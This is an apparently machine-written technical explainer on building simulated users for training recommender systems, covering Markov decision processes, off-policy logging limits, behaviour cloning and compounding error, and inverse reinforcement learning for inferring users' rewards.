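# Simulated users for training recommender systems: modelling intention with inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation

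## Why train a recommender on simulated users?

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show a person from a catalogue too large to browse, such as products in a shop, videos in a feed or advertisements beside a news story. Most recommenders learn from logs, the stored records of what earlier visitors saw and did. Some learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. This takes far more trial and error than paying customers will tolerate, so researchers build user simulators, programs that respond to recommendations in place of real users. Engineers can then train or test a recommender without real people.

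The simplest simulators reproduce the click patterns found in the logs. More ambitious ones try to model what the user wanted, often using one of two techniques. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal that would explain a person's choices. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a simulated user until a second program can no longer distinguish its behaviour from a real user's. Simulated users need to be accurate because the recommenders trained on them will eventually serve real people.

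### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

When a shopper searches for running shoes in a retail app, the recommender shows a page of items. The shopper can click on an item for a closer look, turn to the next page, buy something or leave. The recommender keeps choosing pages to show until the shopper leaves.

A conventional recommender predicts which item on each page a person is most likely to pick. In *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, Shani, Brafman and Heckerman (2013) argued that recommendation is a decision problem, because a recommendation also affects what can happen afterwards. In their example, an electronics site can suggest a video camera, which the customer will buy with probability 0.5, or a video recorder, with probability 0.6. A recommender based only on prediction would suggest the recorder, but camera owners come back for accessories. Suppose, using made-up figures,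 that either sale earns 10 and a camera buyer's later accessory purchases earn another 4. Suggesting the recorder is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and suggesting the camera is worth 0.5 × 14 = 7.

The standard way to write such problems down is the Markov decision process. The state, s, is the information available at a given step: for the shopper, a profile, the search request and the pages and responses so far. The action, a, is the page to show next. The reward, r, is the score for that step. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, a simulator of customers on the Chinese retail site Taobao, used the simplest possible reward, 1 for a purchase and 0 for anything else. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and the shopper's behaviour enters the problem there. A policy, finally, is a rule that gives the probability of each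 action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted total,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the current page counts. With γ = 0.9 a purchase three pages from now counts for about 0.73 of a purchase today.

"Markov" means that the next step depends on the past only through the current state, so the state has to contain everything relevant. Shani and his co-authors used the customer's last one to five selections as the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026) describes a fuller state, with a user profile, past recommendations and responses, the context of the request and the user's remaining patience. Neither state includes what the shopper came for, except to the extent that it can be inferred from the history.

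### The price of learning on real people

A recommender has a very large number of possible pages to choose from. KuaiRand-Pure, a public dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, contains 7,551 videos, which is small for a commercial catalogue, but ten of them can be arranged on a page in roughly 6 × 10³⁸ ways. A learning program need not try every page, because it generalises from similar ones, but it does have to try many bad pages to learn that they are bad. *RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018) points to the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which learned from many millions of simulated games. A shop does not have enough customers to run that many trials.

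Kuaishou's data also give an idea of how much less people watch when recommendations are bad. For a time, the app occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with another drawn at random from a fixed pool. Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared the two kinds of recommendation for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos in *When Category Means Move* (2026). On average, people watched 34% of a video's length when the recommender had chosen it and 13% when it was picked at random. Those users saw a single random video among chosen ones, but a recommender that started with no training would fill whole pages with random videos until it improved.

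Shani and colleagues expected commercial sites to refuse any system that gave poor recommendations while it learned, and reported that it was nearly impossible to persuade a site even to compare two systems. Live trials are hard to run even with a finished system and a random split of users. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which draws on work on advertisements for Microsoft's Bing search engine, notes that each trial needs a complete implementation of the change, typically runs for a couple of months and competes with other trials for traffic. *KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a vicious circle in which an immature recommender annoys its users and then trains on their annoyed responses, which makes the training worse.

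### What a log leaves out

Learning from logs alone is difficult, though they cost almost nothing by comparison, because improving a recommender requires repeatedly estimating what a user would have done on a different page. A log holds responses only to the pages that the logging policy (the recommender running at the time) chose.

Statisticians can partly solve this problem by reweighting the logged records, provided the logging policy involved some randomness. Each record is weighted by the probability that the new policy would show that page, divided by the probability that the old one did, so pages the new policy favours count for more. Rohde and colleagues explain that as the two policies diverge, some weights become huge, and capping them biases the estimate. The method fails when the old policy had no randomness. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking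 Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, observe that large commercial systems often run such policies because random choices are risky and inefficient. In their toy example, three items can appear in six orders, and the old recommender always shows the same one. The new recommender shows that order a tenth of the time and otherwise shows orders that no user in the log ever saw. The standard estimator counts those unseen orders as worth zero.

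Tanaka and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on users clicking unpredictably, even on a fixed page. It weights records by how likely a click on each item is under the new and old policies. This works in the toy case because all three items were on the page and each had some chance of a click. But the method has no data on items that the old recommender never showed, because users could not click them.

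Logs can also mislead about pages that users did see. Bottou and colleagues took 4,000 Bing result pages and asked how a strong advertisement at the top affects clicks on the one below it. Overall, the second advertisement had a click rate of 7.5% under a strong one and 6.2% under a weak one. But when they separated the pages by how promising the second advertisement was, its click rate was lower under a strong one in both groups: 4.8% against 5.1% for the less promising advertisements, and 15.6% against 18.1% for the more promising ones. Their likeliest explanation is the user's intention. People who search with a purchase in mind get stronger advertisements in every position and also click more in every position, so strong top advertisements can coincide with more clicks on the second without causing them. The counts are small (one of the four combinations has 32 clicks), and they warn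 that another hidden factor could reverse the result again. The example illustrates how a user's intention can affect both the page and the response without being recorded in the log.

The Kuaishou comparison supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between chosen and random recommendations by content category, and attributed 73% of it to the same videos doing worse when shown at random, rather than to a different mix of videos. This suggests that a video's logged average largely reflects whom the recommender picked to see it, although the data omit each video's position in the list, which may explain some of the difference. The ranof categories changed much less than their levels did (a rank correlation of 0.78), so logs are still a useful guide to what people like.

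### The parts of a simulator

A simulator will return a response to any page, including pages that nobody has seen. It has no more information about those pages than the log did, but it adds assumptions about users, which are built into four parts. A generator supplies the users, with their tastes and requests. A response model gives the probability of each response to the page shown. An update rule then changes the user's state, because someone who has just bought running shoes wants something else next. A leaving rule determines when the visit ends.

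RecoGym, which Rohde and colleagues built for research on online advertising, is a minimal version of the loop. The "reset" command creates a random synthetic user. The "step" command takes one recommendation and returns any new browsing by that user, a reward that records whether the user clicked, and a flag that marks the end of the visit, at which point "reset" runs again. Rohde and colleagues wrote the users' behaviour by hand, with settings the experimenter can adjust. One setting controls how closely the products people browse match the advertisements they click. At one extreme, browsing alone is enough to rank the advertisements correctly, but further from that extreme, only clicks on advertisements help.

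Google's *RecSim* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) is also hand-written, though it is more of a toolkit. The developer specifies users' preferences, their hidden state, how that state changes and how they choose from a list. Because experimenters know the right answer, having written it in, they can test whether an algorithm copes with, say, users who tire of repetition before worrying about how quickly real users tire. For the same reason, such a simulator is poor evidence about real users. Mladenov and Hsu (2019), who announced RecSim for Google, said that high fidelity in every element of user behaviour was not an explicit goal.

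A learned simulator takes its response model from logs, and Virtual Taobao also learns its customer generator from them. In practice, much of a "learned" simulator may still be hand-made, as in KuaiSim, which Zhao and colleagues built on the Kuaishou data. KuaiSim draws its users from the log. A neural network trained on logged responses uses a user's profile and history to predict the probability of each kind of feedback, such as a click, a like or a long view, and a penalty lowers those probabilities when the items on a page are similar. Users leave according to a hand-made rule. Each user starts with a certain amount of patience, loses it faster when the recommendations are poor, and quits when it falls to a threshold. The experimenter chooses the starting amount, the rate of loss and the threshold.

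Those settings affect the results of experiments. Si and Wei trained and tested a new recommender in KuaiSim in 2026 and changed the rule for when users leave to suit their question. In one version, a page with at least one positive response uses up 1 unit of the user's patience and a page without any uses up 2; in another, the amounts are 0.4 and 2. Their main measure of success was the length of the visit, and under the more patient setting several of the competing recommenders reached the maximum of 48 steps, so that measure could not separate them. Si and Wei also inspected the learned part of the simulator and found that simulated clicks varied little between users, while simulated likes depended more on individual taste. Training on those clicks therefore does little to teach a recommender how users differ.

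*More Than a Score* (2026) describes two traditional kinds of user simulator, handcrafted and learned, and a more recent kind built on large language models. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) found simulators of this recent kind in about a quarter of the 2025 papers they surveyed on language-model agents in recommendation.

### The shopper's side of the exchange

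A response model takes a situation and gives the probability of each action, which makes it a policy too. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, define a simulated user in just these terms, as a function from a state (the task, the system, the user's characteristics and the history so far) to the user's next action. One can therefore describe the whole exchange from either end. To the recommender, the shopper is the environment that responds to its actions. To the shopper, the recommender is. Shi and colleagues set out both descriptions for Taobao:

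| | Recommender | Shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | the shopper | the recommender |
| State | the shopper's features and search request | the same, plus the page on show and its page number |
| Action | choose a page of items | buy, turn the page or leave |
| Reward | 1 for a purchase, otherwise 0 | unknown |

Shi and colleagues could easily define the recommender's reward, since it expressed Taobao's own business goal, but the shopper's reward was unknown. They also warned that retraining the recommender changes the shopper's environment, so a model of the shopper fitted under the old recommender may fail under the new one.

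### Behaviour and intention

Behaviour here means the actions a log records, such as clicks, page turns, purchases and departures. Intention means the wants and current need that explain those actions. A simulator can represent intention as a reward function (the unknown entry for the shopper) or as a hidden part of the user's state. Two shoppers might each turn three pages of running shoes and leave. Their logs would be identical even if one wanted a waterproof pair and saw none while the other was killing time on a train. If shown a page of waterproof shoes, the first would probably buy and the second would probably turn the page again.

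*Beyond Action Imitation* (2026), a study of simulated users for online advertising, criticises RecoGym, RecSim, Virtual Taobao and KuaiSim for modelling observable actions while giving little insight into the decisions behind them. This is slightly unfair to RecSim, whose users do have hidden interests and levels of satisfaction, although a developer specifies these rather than inferring them from real people. *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021) describes a later platform that can make such inferences. Given real clicks, ratings and comments, it computes the preferences, intents and satisfaction most likely to have produced them. These estimates can only be as good as the user model's assumptions about how a satisfied or dissatisfied person clicks.

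The first of two reasons for doing this is prediction. A simulator that captures why the first shopper left provides some basis for predicting responses to a page that no logged user ever saw, and training a new recommender requires such predictions. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes a user model of this type, which learns a reward function to explain each user's behaviour and then serves as the training environment.

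The other reason is that clicks and purchases, though easy to count, are at best a stand-in for whether the visit did the person any good. Mladenov and Hsu also proposed judging the quality of an experience from the user's inferred satisfaction. An estimate of what people want could, in principle, replace clicks as the recommender's goal.

A method can predict users' behaviour well without giving the recommender a better goal. For example, a reader might open every alarming headline at midnight and regret it in the morning. A reward function that scores alarming headlines highly will predict this reader's clicks very well, including clicks on headlines not yet written. But if the recommender uses the same function as its goal, it will fill the reader's page with alarming headlines.

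## Why can a simulator that copies clicks fail when the recommender changes?

The most direct way to build a simulated user is to train a model on logged records that each pair a situation with the shopper's next action. The model learns to predict the action from the situation, which is called behaviour cloning. *An Adversarial Imitation Click Model for Information Retrieval* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual click models, which predict which search results people will click, in this category.

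Write π(a | s) for the probability that the simulated user takes action a in situation s. Training chooses the policy π with the smallest loss

L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over every logged pair of situation and action. If a shopper clicked and the model gave that click a probability of 0.6, the record adds −log 0.6, or about 0.51, to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it would add 2.30. When 100 shoppers met the same situation and 60 of them clicked, the prediction with the lowest loss is 0.6.

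A simulator that copies clicks is trained only on situations that real users reached under the recommender that produced the log, and its input always includes the user's true history. In a simulation, a different recommender chooses the pages, and the history consists of the simulator's own earlier outputs. Either difference can make the simulator inaccurate even if it fits the log well, and so can a change in what the user needs.

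### Errors that build on each other

Suppose a simulated shopper looking for running shoes clicks on a tent because the model slightly overestimated the probability of that click. The tent is now part of the simulated history. Few logged shoppers looked at tents between pairs of shoes, so the model has little data for predicting the next click. That prediction is more likely to be wrong, and another odd click would take the history further from anything in the log.

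*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a visit and ε the probability that the copy errs at a step, measured in the situations that the demonstrator (here, the real user) met. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the copy's total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²ε. One factor of T arises because the copy has T chances to err, and the other because a single error can spoil up to T steps.

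Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the corresponding limit for a copy whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself. If we count wrong actions, the copy makes at most Tε more than the demonstrator over a visit of T steps. For a visit of 20 steps and an error rate of 0.02, the limit is 20² × 0.02 = 8 extra wrong actions when training covered only the demonstrator's situations, and 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 when it covered the copy's own.

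Eight mistakes is an upper bound, and many problems will produce far fewer. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example from Kääriäinen. Its formula matches a sequence in which one error makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels it. With the same figures, the formula gives about 3.3 mistakes.

The paper's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the copy, asks the demonstrator for the right action in every situation the copy reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. This works for a racing game, one of the paper's tests, because a human player can say how to steer from any point on the track. It doesn't work for a simulator trained on last year's shopping log, because nobody can ask a shopper in the log what she would have clicked next if she had just looked at a tent.

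A partial substitute is to feed the model its own predicted clicks during training. *Neural Click Models for Recommender Systems* (Shirokikh, Shenbin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on logs from a video-streaming service and a mobile game. Models trained only on the true earlier clicks performed significantly worse, and using predicted clicks in about a fifth of the training rounds was enough to prevent that drop in performance.

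Dai and colleagues used logs from the Chinese search engine Sogou to test whether models that predict single clicks accurately also generate realistic click sequences. They measured perplexity, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 2 for a model that gives every outcome a probability of one half. When predicting one click at a time from the true earlier clicks, two models performed almost equally. The user browsing model, an older design in which the chance of looking at a result depends on the position of the last click, scored 1.190, and a newer neural network scored 1.183. Each model then generated complete click sequences, and the researchers tested how well a second model, trained on real clicks, could predict them. The second model scored 1.14 on real clicks, 1.26 on the neural network's and 3.38 on the browsing model's. A developer who checked only one-step accuracy would have missed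 this difference. The test does not show that compounding errors caused it, because a model with the wrong structure could also generate unrealistic sequences.

### When cloning escapes the penalty

The T² bound helped motivate many alternatives to behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning is often better than its reputation. The analysis starts from the probability that the copy departs from the demonstrator at least once during a visit. If the total reward of a visit (any score, such as the number of clicks) lies between 0 and R, the copy falls short by at most R times that probability. With a step error of 0.02, the probability can be up to 0.4 over 20 steps, so with R = 20 the shortfall is at most 8, the same figure the T² bound gives.

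But minimising the log loss over every step amounts to finding the policy under which the complete logged visits are most probable. It therefore controls the error over whole visits directly. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

8R × log(2N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of logged visits and N the number of policies that the model can represent. The length of the visit does not appear.

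The limit can still depend on T through R or N. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the limit grows in proportion to T, which is still slower than T². N stays fixed only if the model uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the copy did no worse as episodes grew longer. It did do worse in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, and they attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex policy.

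The theorem fits users less well than walking figures. Users may click on an item one day and ignore it the next, and when a demonstrator's actions vary at random, the number of visits needed can again grow with T² if every step earns a reward. This is not a reason to abandon cloning, because Foster and colleagues proved that no imitation method can avoid that growth in general, even one that can question the demonstrator. A more serious problem is that the theorem requires the true policy to be among those the model can represent. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the copy the same network design as the demonstrator, which nobody can do for a shopper. When no available policy matches, the remaining error can again be multiplied by T.

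The theorem's comparison of the copy with the demonstrator also applies only in the environment that produced the demonstrations. A simulated shopper's environment is the recommender, so the guarantee no longer applies once the recommender is replaced, no matter how many visits the old log contains.

### Pages that nobody saw

The cloning loss measures a simulator's predictions only on pages in the log, so two simulators can fit the log equally well and make opposite predictions about a new page. Collecting more visits under the same logging policy will not show which is right.

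A simulator can still make useful predictions about pages that are not in the log by adding assumptions about how people click. *Offline Evaluation of Ranking Policies with Click Models* (2018) criticises methods that search a log for exactly the list under evaluation, because they waste most of the data. If the chance of a click depends only on the item, every list that contains the item is informative. A simulator can then predict clicks on a page with items A and D from a log of one page showing A and B and another showing C and D. But if people compare the items on a page, the prediction may be wrong, and nothing in this log would reveal the mistake.

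Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift*, tested how click models perform when the ranking changes. They wrote simulated users to click on search results that people had rated for relevance, so they could generate responses to any ranking. They trained the click models on rankings that tended to put the most relevant of ten results first, then tested them on the same ten results with the least relevant first. The table gives the perplexities for one type of simulated user, whose behaviour none of the models could represent exactly.

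| Model | Familiar rankings | Reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate of each result, ignoring position | 1.303 | 1.349 |
| Position-based model | 1.304 | 1.303 |
| User browsing model | 1.295 | 1.295 |
| Neural click model | 1.295 | 1.307 |
| The simulated users' true rule | 1.267 | 1.261 |

Some rankings are harder to predict than others, so the fair comparison is between models within a column. On familiar rankings, the raw click rate does as well as the position-based model, which separates the chance that a person looks at a position from the appeal of the result there. Under the reversed ranking, the raw click rate does far worse, because its estimate of each result's appeal included the benefit of the result's old position. The browsing model and the neural model also do equally well on familiar rankings but differ under the reversed one.

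The browsing model did well in Deffayet and colleagues' test but produced poor click sequences in Dai and colleagues' test. The data and implementations differed, and so did the task. Deffayet and colleagues gave the model the true earlier clicks, so its errors could not build up. A model can evidently handle new pages well and still generate unrealistic visits.

Training a recommender tests a simulator harder than prediction does, because training searches for whatever the simulator scores highly. Deffayet and colleagues imitated this search by sampling 40,320 of the 3.6 million possible orders of ten results. For each click model, they picked the order with the most predicted clicks and counted the clicks it received from the simulated users. In some set-ups, the orders picked using the two most flexible models received no more clicks than sorting the results by estimated relevance, and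 sometimes fewer. Simpler models often led to better orders, even though their one-step predictions were worse. A search for the highest prediction tends to find predictions that are too high. Model exploitation is when a recommender benefits from such errors during training.

### A need already met

A simulator can also fail on a product that appears in the log, even if it fits the log perfectly. Suppose a shopper who needs a phone charger clicks with probability 0.6 whenever a page shows chargers, buys one on the first click, and after that clicks on chargers with probability 0.02. Suppose also that the logging policy never showed chargers to anyone who had bought one. Every logged response to a page of chargers then comes from someone who still needed one, so the simulator learns a click probability of 0.6.

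A new recommender shows ten pages of chargers in a row. If the copy keeps using the probability it learned, it predicts 10 × 0.6 = 6 clicks. The real shopper will almost certainly click at least once, since the chance of ignoring all ten pages is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. The first click takes 1.7 pages on average, which leaves about 8.3 pages at 0.02 clicks each, or 0.17 more clicks, for a real total of about 1.2.

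The error is large enough to change which pages the recommender chooses. If ten varied pages would earn 3 clicks from the same shopper, a recommender trained on the copy will still choose the chargers, because the copy predicts 6 clicks for them. It will then get less than half of the clicks that the varied pages would have earned.

Adding past purchases to the simulator's input does not solve the problem, because the log contains nobody who bought a charger and then saw more chargers, so the simulator has to extrapolate from other goods. It may correctly predict that the buyer ignores the chargers if the log shows people ignoring kettles after buying one, but it may wrongly predict more clicks if most of the repeat visits in the log are for coffee.

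Modelling intention helps here only if the model represents whether the shopper's need has been met. A reward function that scores chargers highly because shoppers in the log often clicked on them leads to the same 6 clicks. The model needs a hidden state for "still needs a charger" and a rule that changes it after the purchase. The log has no examples of this change, so the designer has to write the rule or infer it from what people do after buying other things.

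Such a rule can also be wrong. One click model in Deffayet and colleagues' comparison, the dynamic Bayesian network, assumes that a click may satisfy the user and that a satisfied user stops looking at further results. When the simulated users followed this rule, the model almost always gave the best predictions, on old and new rankings alike. When they followed other rules, its predictions on new rankings were very poor.

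### A cloned simulator tested against a real launch

Cloned users have still predicted how a new policy would affect real people. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) simulated new users of YouTube Music. These users start by scrolling through a list of artists and selecting the ones they like, and they can stop whenever they want. The service chooses the artists further down the list based on their earlier selections.

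Hsu and colleagues' simulator has two parts. The first generates a synthetic newcomer with a location, a device and a list of favourite artists. It learned to generate these lists from the music that real users played in their first weeks on the service. The second is a neural network that predicts, for each artist, whether the newcomer selects or skips it and whether they carry on. Hsu and colleagues fitted both parts by making the logged data as probable as possible, which for the second part is behaviour cloning. The favourite artists still give the model some information about taste that the onboarding clicks alone would not.

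The simulator was trained on logs from an older policy, then used to run 200,000 simulated users against a new policy that prioritized artists a newcomer seemed likely to select. YouTube Music then launched the new policy, so the forecast could be compared with the logs of 500,000 real users.

| Change from the old policy | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | +1.36% | −1.02% |
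| Live trial before launch (134,000 users) | −0.76% | −1.25% |
| After launch | +1.17% | −0.78% |

The simulation came closer to the real outcome than the live trial did, although the trial's estimate for selections had a margin of error of about four percentage points. The user model also scored about as well on the post-launch logs (0.760) as on its training data (0.763). This score appears to be the probability that the model ranks an artist the user selected above one the user skipped, not the share of predictions that were right.

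Hsu and colleagues give two conditions for results like these. The logs must contain varied trajectories, either because several policies produced them or because users are unpredictable, and the new policy must not differ radically from those that produced the logs. They believe their case met both conditions. The test was fairly undemanding, since the new policy changed the totals by only about 1%, and the margins of error for the change in both simulated and real selections just include zero.

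In a second experiment, Hsu and colleagues used the simulator to compare settings of a later policy, and also tested three of the settings on real users. The simulator ranked the three correctly by the number of artists selected but incorrectly by the number shown. The differences were small compared with the margins of error, so neither ranking is strong evidence about the simulator's accuracy.

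Simulating more users would narrow those margins on the simulator's side, but Hsu and colleagues note that it would not correct errors in the user model itself. They worry most about good policies that the simulator underrates, because developers may discard these without testing them, whereas a live trial will expose an overrated policy. They suggest measuring how far a new policy is from the logged ones before trusting a forecast. *An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models* (Deffayet, Hager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure, calculated without a live trial, that helps predict which click models will remain reliable under a new ranking policy.

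Choosing among a few policies close to the old one is also easier than reinforcement learning, which can move a recommender far from anything in the logs. Hsu and colleagues recommend moving in stages, adding the data from each live trial to the simulator's training set before going further. This resembles DAgger, with real users providing the missing responses to pages that the new recommender shows. Each stage requires some live testing, which simulation was meant to reduce.

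## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a user's reward from choices?

A cloned simulator becomes less reliable as a new recommender moves away from the one that produced the log. But what a shopper wants from running shoes probably stays the same when the shop replaces its recommender. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer these more stable preferences by searching for a reward function that would explain the shopper's behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. A simulator can then use the inferred reward function to score the items on an unfamiliar page and predict a choice from the scores.

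Li and de Rijke (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, set out the problem for users of search engines, recommenders and similar systems. The researcher has a log of what users did in a variety of circumstances and a model of how the system responds to each action. The task is to find the users' reward function. The simplest methods assume that the reward in a situation s is a weighted sum of features,

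R(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

where each f describes something about the situation (say, whether the shopper is looking at a waterproof shoe) and each θ is an unknown weight. The total reward of a trajectory is the sum of R over its situations.

One might look for weights that make the logged behaviour the best possible. Setting every weight to zero achieves this, since every trajectory then earns the same, but it explains nothing. People also make mistakes, so there may be no useful weights under which everything in the log is optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for mistakes by making better trajectories more probable instead of certain. In their model, the probability of a trajectory ζ is

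P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z,

where R(ζ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Two visits with the same total are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a visit e (about 2.72) times as likely. A visit worth 5 is therefore about 7.4 times as likely as a visit worth 3.

The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the feature averages in the log, such as the mean number of waterproof shoes viewed per visit. The exponential form gives the most evenly spread of these distributions, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

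A program fits the weights by maximising the probability of the logged trajectories. At each step it compares the average feature totals in the log with those the model predicts. If real shoppers view 1.5 waterproof shoes per visit and the model predicts 0.9, the program raises the weight on waterproofing. It stops when the averages match. For each new set of weights, the program has to work out what a user with those weights would do, which requires a model of the system. When the system's responses are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. This assumption is more plausible for a road network than for a feed whose next page the user cannot predict.

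The researchers tested their model on location records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, describing each route by its types of road and its turns. On 7,403 trips kept out of the fitting, the route that the model rated most likely matched the driver's for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. An IRL model that treated each turn as a separate decision reached 77.3%, so most of the gain came from fitting a reward at all. However, the researchers gave the model each trip's destination, so the reward explained only how drivers prefer to reach a known place. The log of a shopping visit doesn't record the shopper's goal, such as whether they wanted waterproof shoes or were killing time on a train.

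Li and de Rijke applied the same method to visitor logs from an archaeological museum with displays on eight topics, fitting separate weights to 1,135 visits by children and 3,559 by adults. Food had the highest weight in both groups. The weight on death was 0.65 for children and 0.13 for adults, and they attributed the difference to children's curiosity about scary things. But the children's weights were higher for seven of the eight topics, and adding the same amount to every topic's weight would not change the predicted choices in visits of a given length. Death ranked sixth of the eight topics for children and seventh for adults, so the results support a much weaker claim about children's interest in death than the raw weights suggest.

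### Simulated callers

User simulation with IRL goes back to research on spoken dialogue systems, which handle spoken requests, such as one for a cheap Italian restaurant. Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2011), in *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning*, observed that existing simulators mainly tried to reproduce the statistics of a reference set of dialogues. They proposed instead to infer the reward behind the user's side of the conversation. Erbacher, Soulier and Denoyer (2022), in *State of the Art of User Simulation approaches for conversational information retrieval*, report that the experiment used dialogues about tourist information.

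*Clustering Behaviors Of Spoken Dialogue Systems Users* (Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues, 2012) describes such a user for a restaurant system that needs a location, a cuisine and a price range. The user's state consists of the system's last utterance and whether the user has yet to mention each item, has given it, or has heard the system confirm it. The user can stay silent, give one item or all of them, confirm, deny or hang up. The unknown reward function expresses the user's preferences over these states.

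Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, explain that a simulated user should have a reward because people who talk to a machine try, perhaps unconsciously, to get as much satisfaction from it as they can. If the system starts asking different questions, a simulated user with the right reward will change its answers to keep earning reward, much as a person would. A simulator fitted to conversations with one fixed system has no basis for adjusting its answers. This could affect the whole of training, because the system's policy changes constantly during reinforcement learning.

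This argument holds only if the reward stays fixed while behaviour changes and users choose well enough for their choices to reveal it. Pietquin and Hastie point out that users make errors and differ from one another. The maximum-entropy model tolerates errors, but a single reward fitted to all users may not describe any of them.

Chandramohan and colleagues addressed this second difficulty in their 2012 paper by grouping users before fitting any reward. They added up the features that occurred in each dialogue, discounting later ones, and grouped dialogues with similar totals. They first tested this on 3,000 dialogues from two hand-written users, an expert who volunteers everything at once and a novice who waits for questions. The groups contained 1,549 and 1,451 dialogues, close to the true counts of 1,544 and 1,456, and showed the right mix of actions. In 480 dialogues with real people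 they found four groups, but had no known types to check them against. *Behavior Specific User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* describes the next step, using IRL to simulate several kinds of user instead of one generic user.

### A user who picks from a page

*Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simpler user, who sees a page of items and clicks on one or none. "No click" counts as an extra option on every page. The user's state s summarises their earlier clicks, and a neural network r(s, a) scores each option a in that state. Songs by an unfamiliar singer might score low until the user plays one, then higher, then lower again when the user gets bored.

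The user assigns a probability φᵢ to each option so as to maximise

Σ φᵢ r(s, aᵢ) + (1/η) H(φ), where H(φ) = −Σ φᵢ log φᵢ.

The first term is the expected reward. H is the entropy, which is largest when all the options are equally likely, and η sets the balance between the two terms. Without the entropy term, the user would always pick the option with the highest score.

At the best set of probabilities, shifting a little probability from one option to another cannot help. The marginal value of each option, r(s, aᵢ) − (1/η)(log φᵢ + 1), must therefore be the same for all of them. It follows that log φᵢ equals η r(s, aᵢ) plus a constant, and because the probabilities add up to 1,

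φᵢ = exp(η r(s, aᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(η r(s, aⱼ)).

This formula, known as the softmax, is the maximum-entropy rule applied to trajectories that contain a single choice. Chen and colleagues also proved that it describes a user who adds a particular kind of random noise to every item's score and picks the item with the highest total. Economists have used this model since the 1970s. Chen and colleagues interpret the noise as exploration of less rewarding items, but it could equally represent influences that the model leaves out, such as an item's position on the page.

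### The game reduces to a choice model

Chen and colleagues train the reward function and the simulated user as opponents in a game. If aₜ is the option that the real user chose on page t, the game is to find

min over r, max over φ of Σₜ [ Σᵢ φᵢ r(sₜ, aᵢ) + (1/η) H(φ) − r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Training adjusts the simulated user φ to maximise its reward, and adjusts the reward function to score real choices above simulated ones. This setup resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitations and another learns to tell them from real examples.

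With the entropy term, however, one can solve half of the game on paper. For any given reward function, the simulated user's best reply is the softmax. Let Z be the sum in its denominator, so that log φᵢ = η r(s, aᵢ) − log Z. Substituting this into the entropy gives

(1/η) H(φ) = −Σ φᵢ r(s, aᵢ) + (1/η) log Z.

The expected reward cancels, and the most that the simulated user can earn on page t is (1/η) log Zₜ. What remains is to choose the reward function that minimises

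Σₜ [ (1/η) log Zₜ − r(sₜ, aₜ) ] = −(1/η) Σₜ log φ(aₜ | sₜ).

Apart from the constant 1/η, the right-hand side is the loss used in behaviour cloning. Solving the game therefore means finding the reward function that makes the logged choices most probable, which is how economists fit a standard choice model called the conditional logit. Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that the simulated user can set its probabilities freely on every page, so two neural networks trained in alternation might reach a slightly different answer.

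The objective includes only states sₜ that the real user reached. Training never makes the simulated user continue from its own earlier clicks, so errors can build up during a simulated visit, as they can with a clone. Generative adversarial imitation learning is meant to address this by judging behaviour that the simulated user generates over whole visits.

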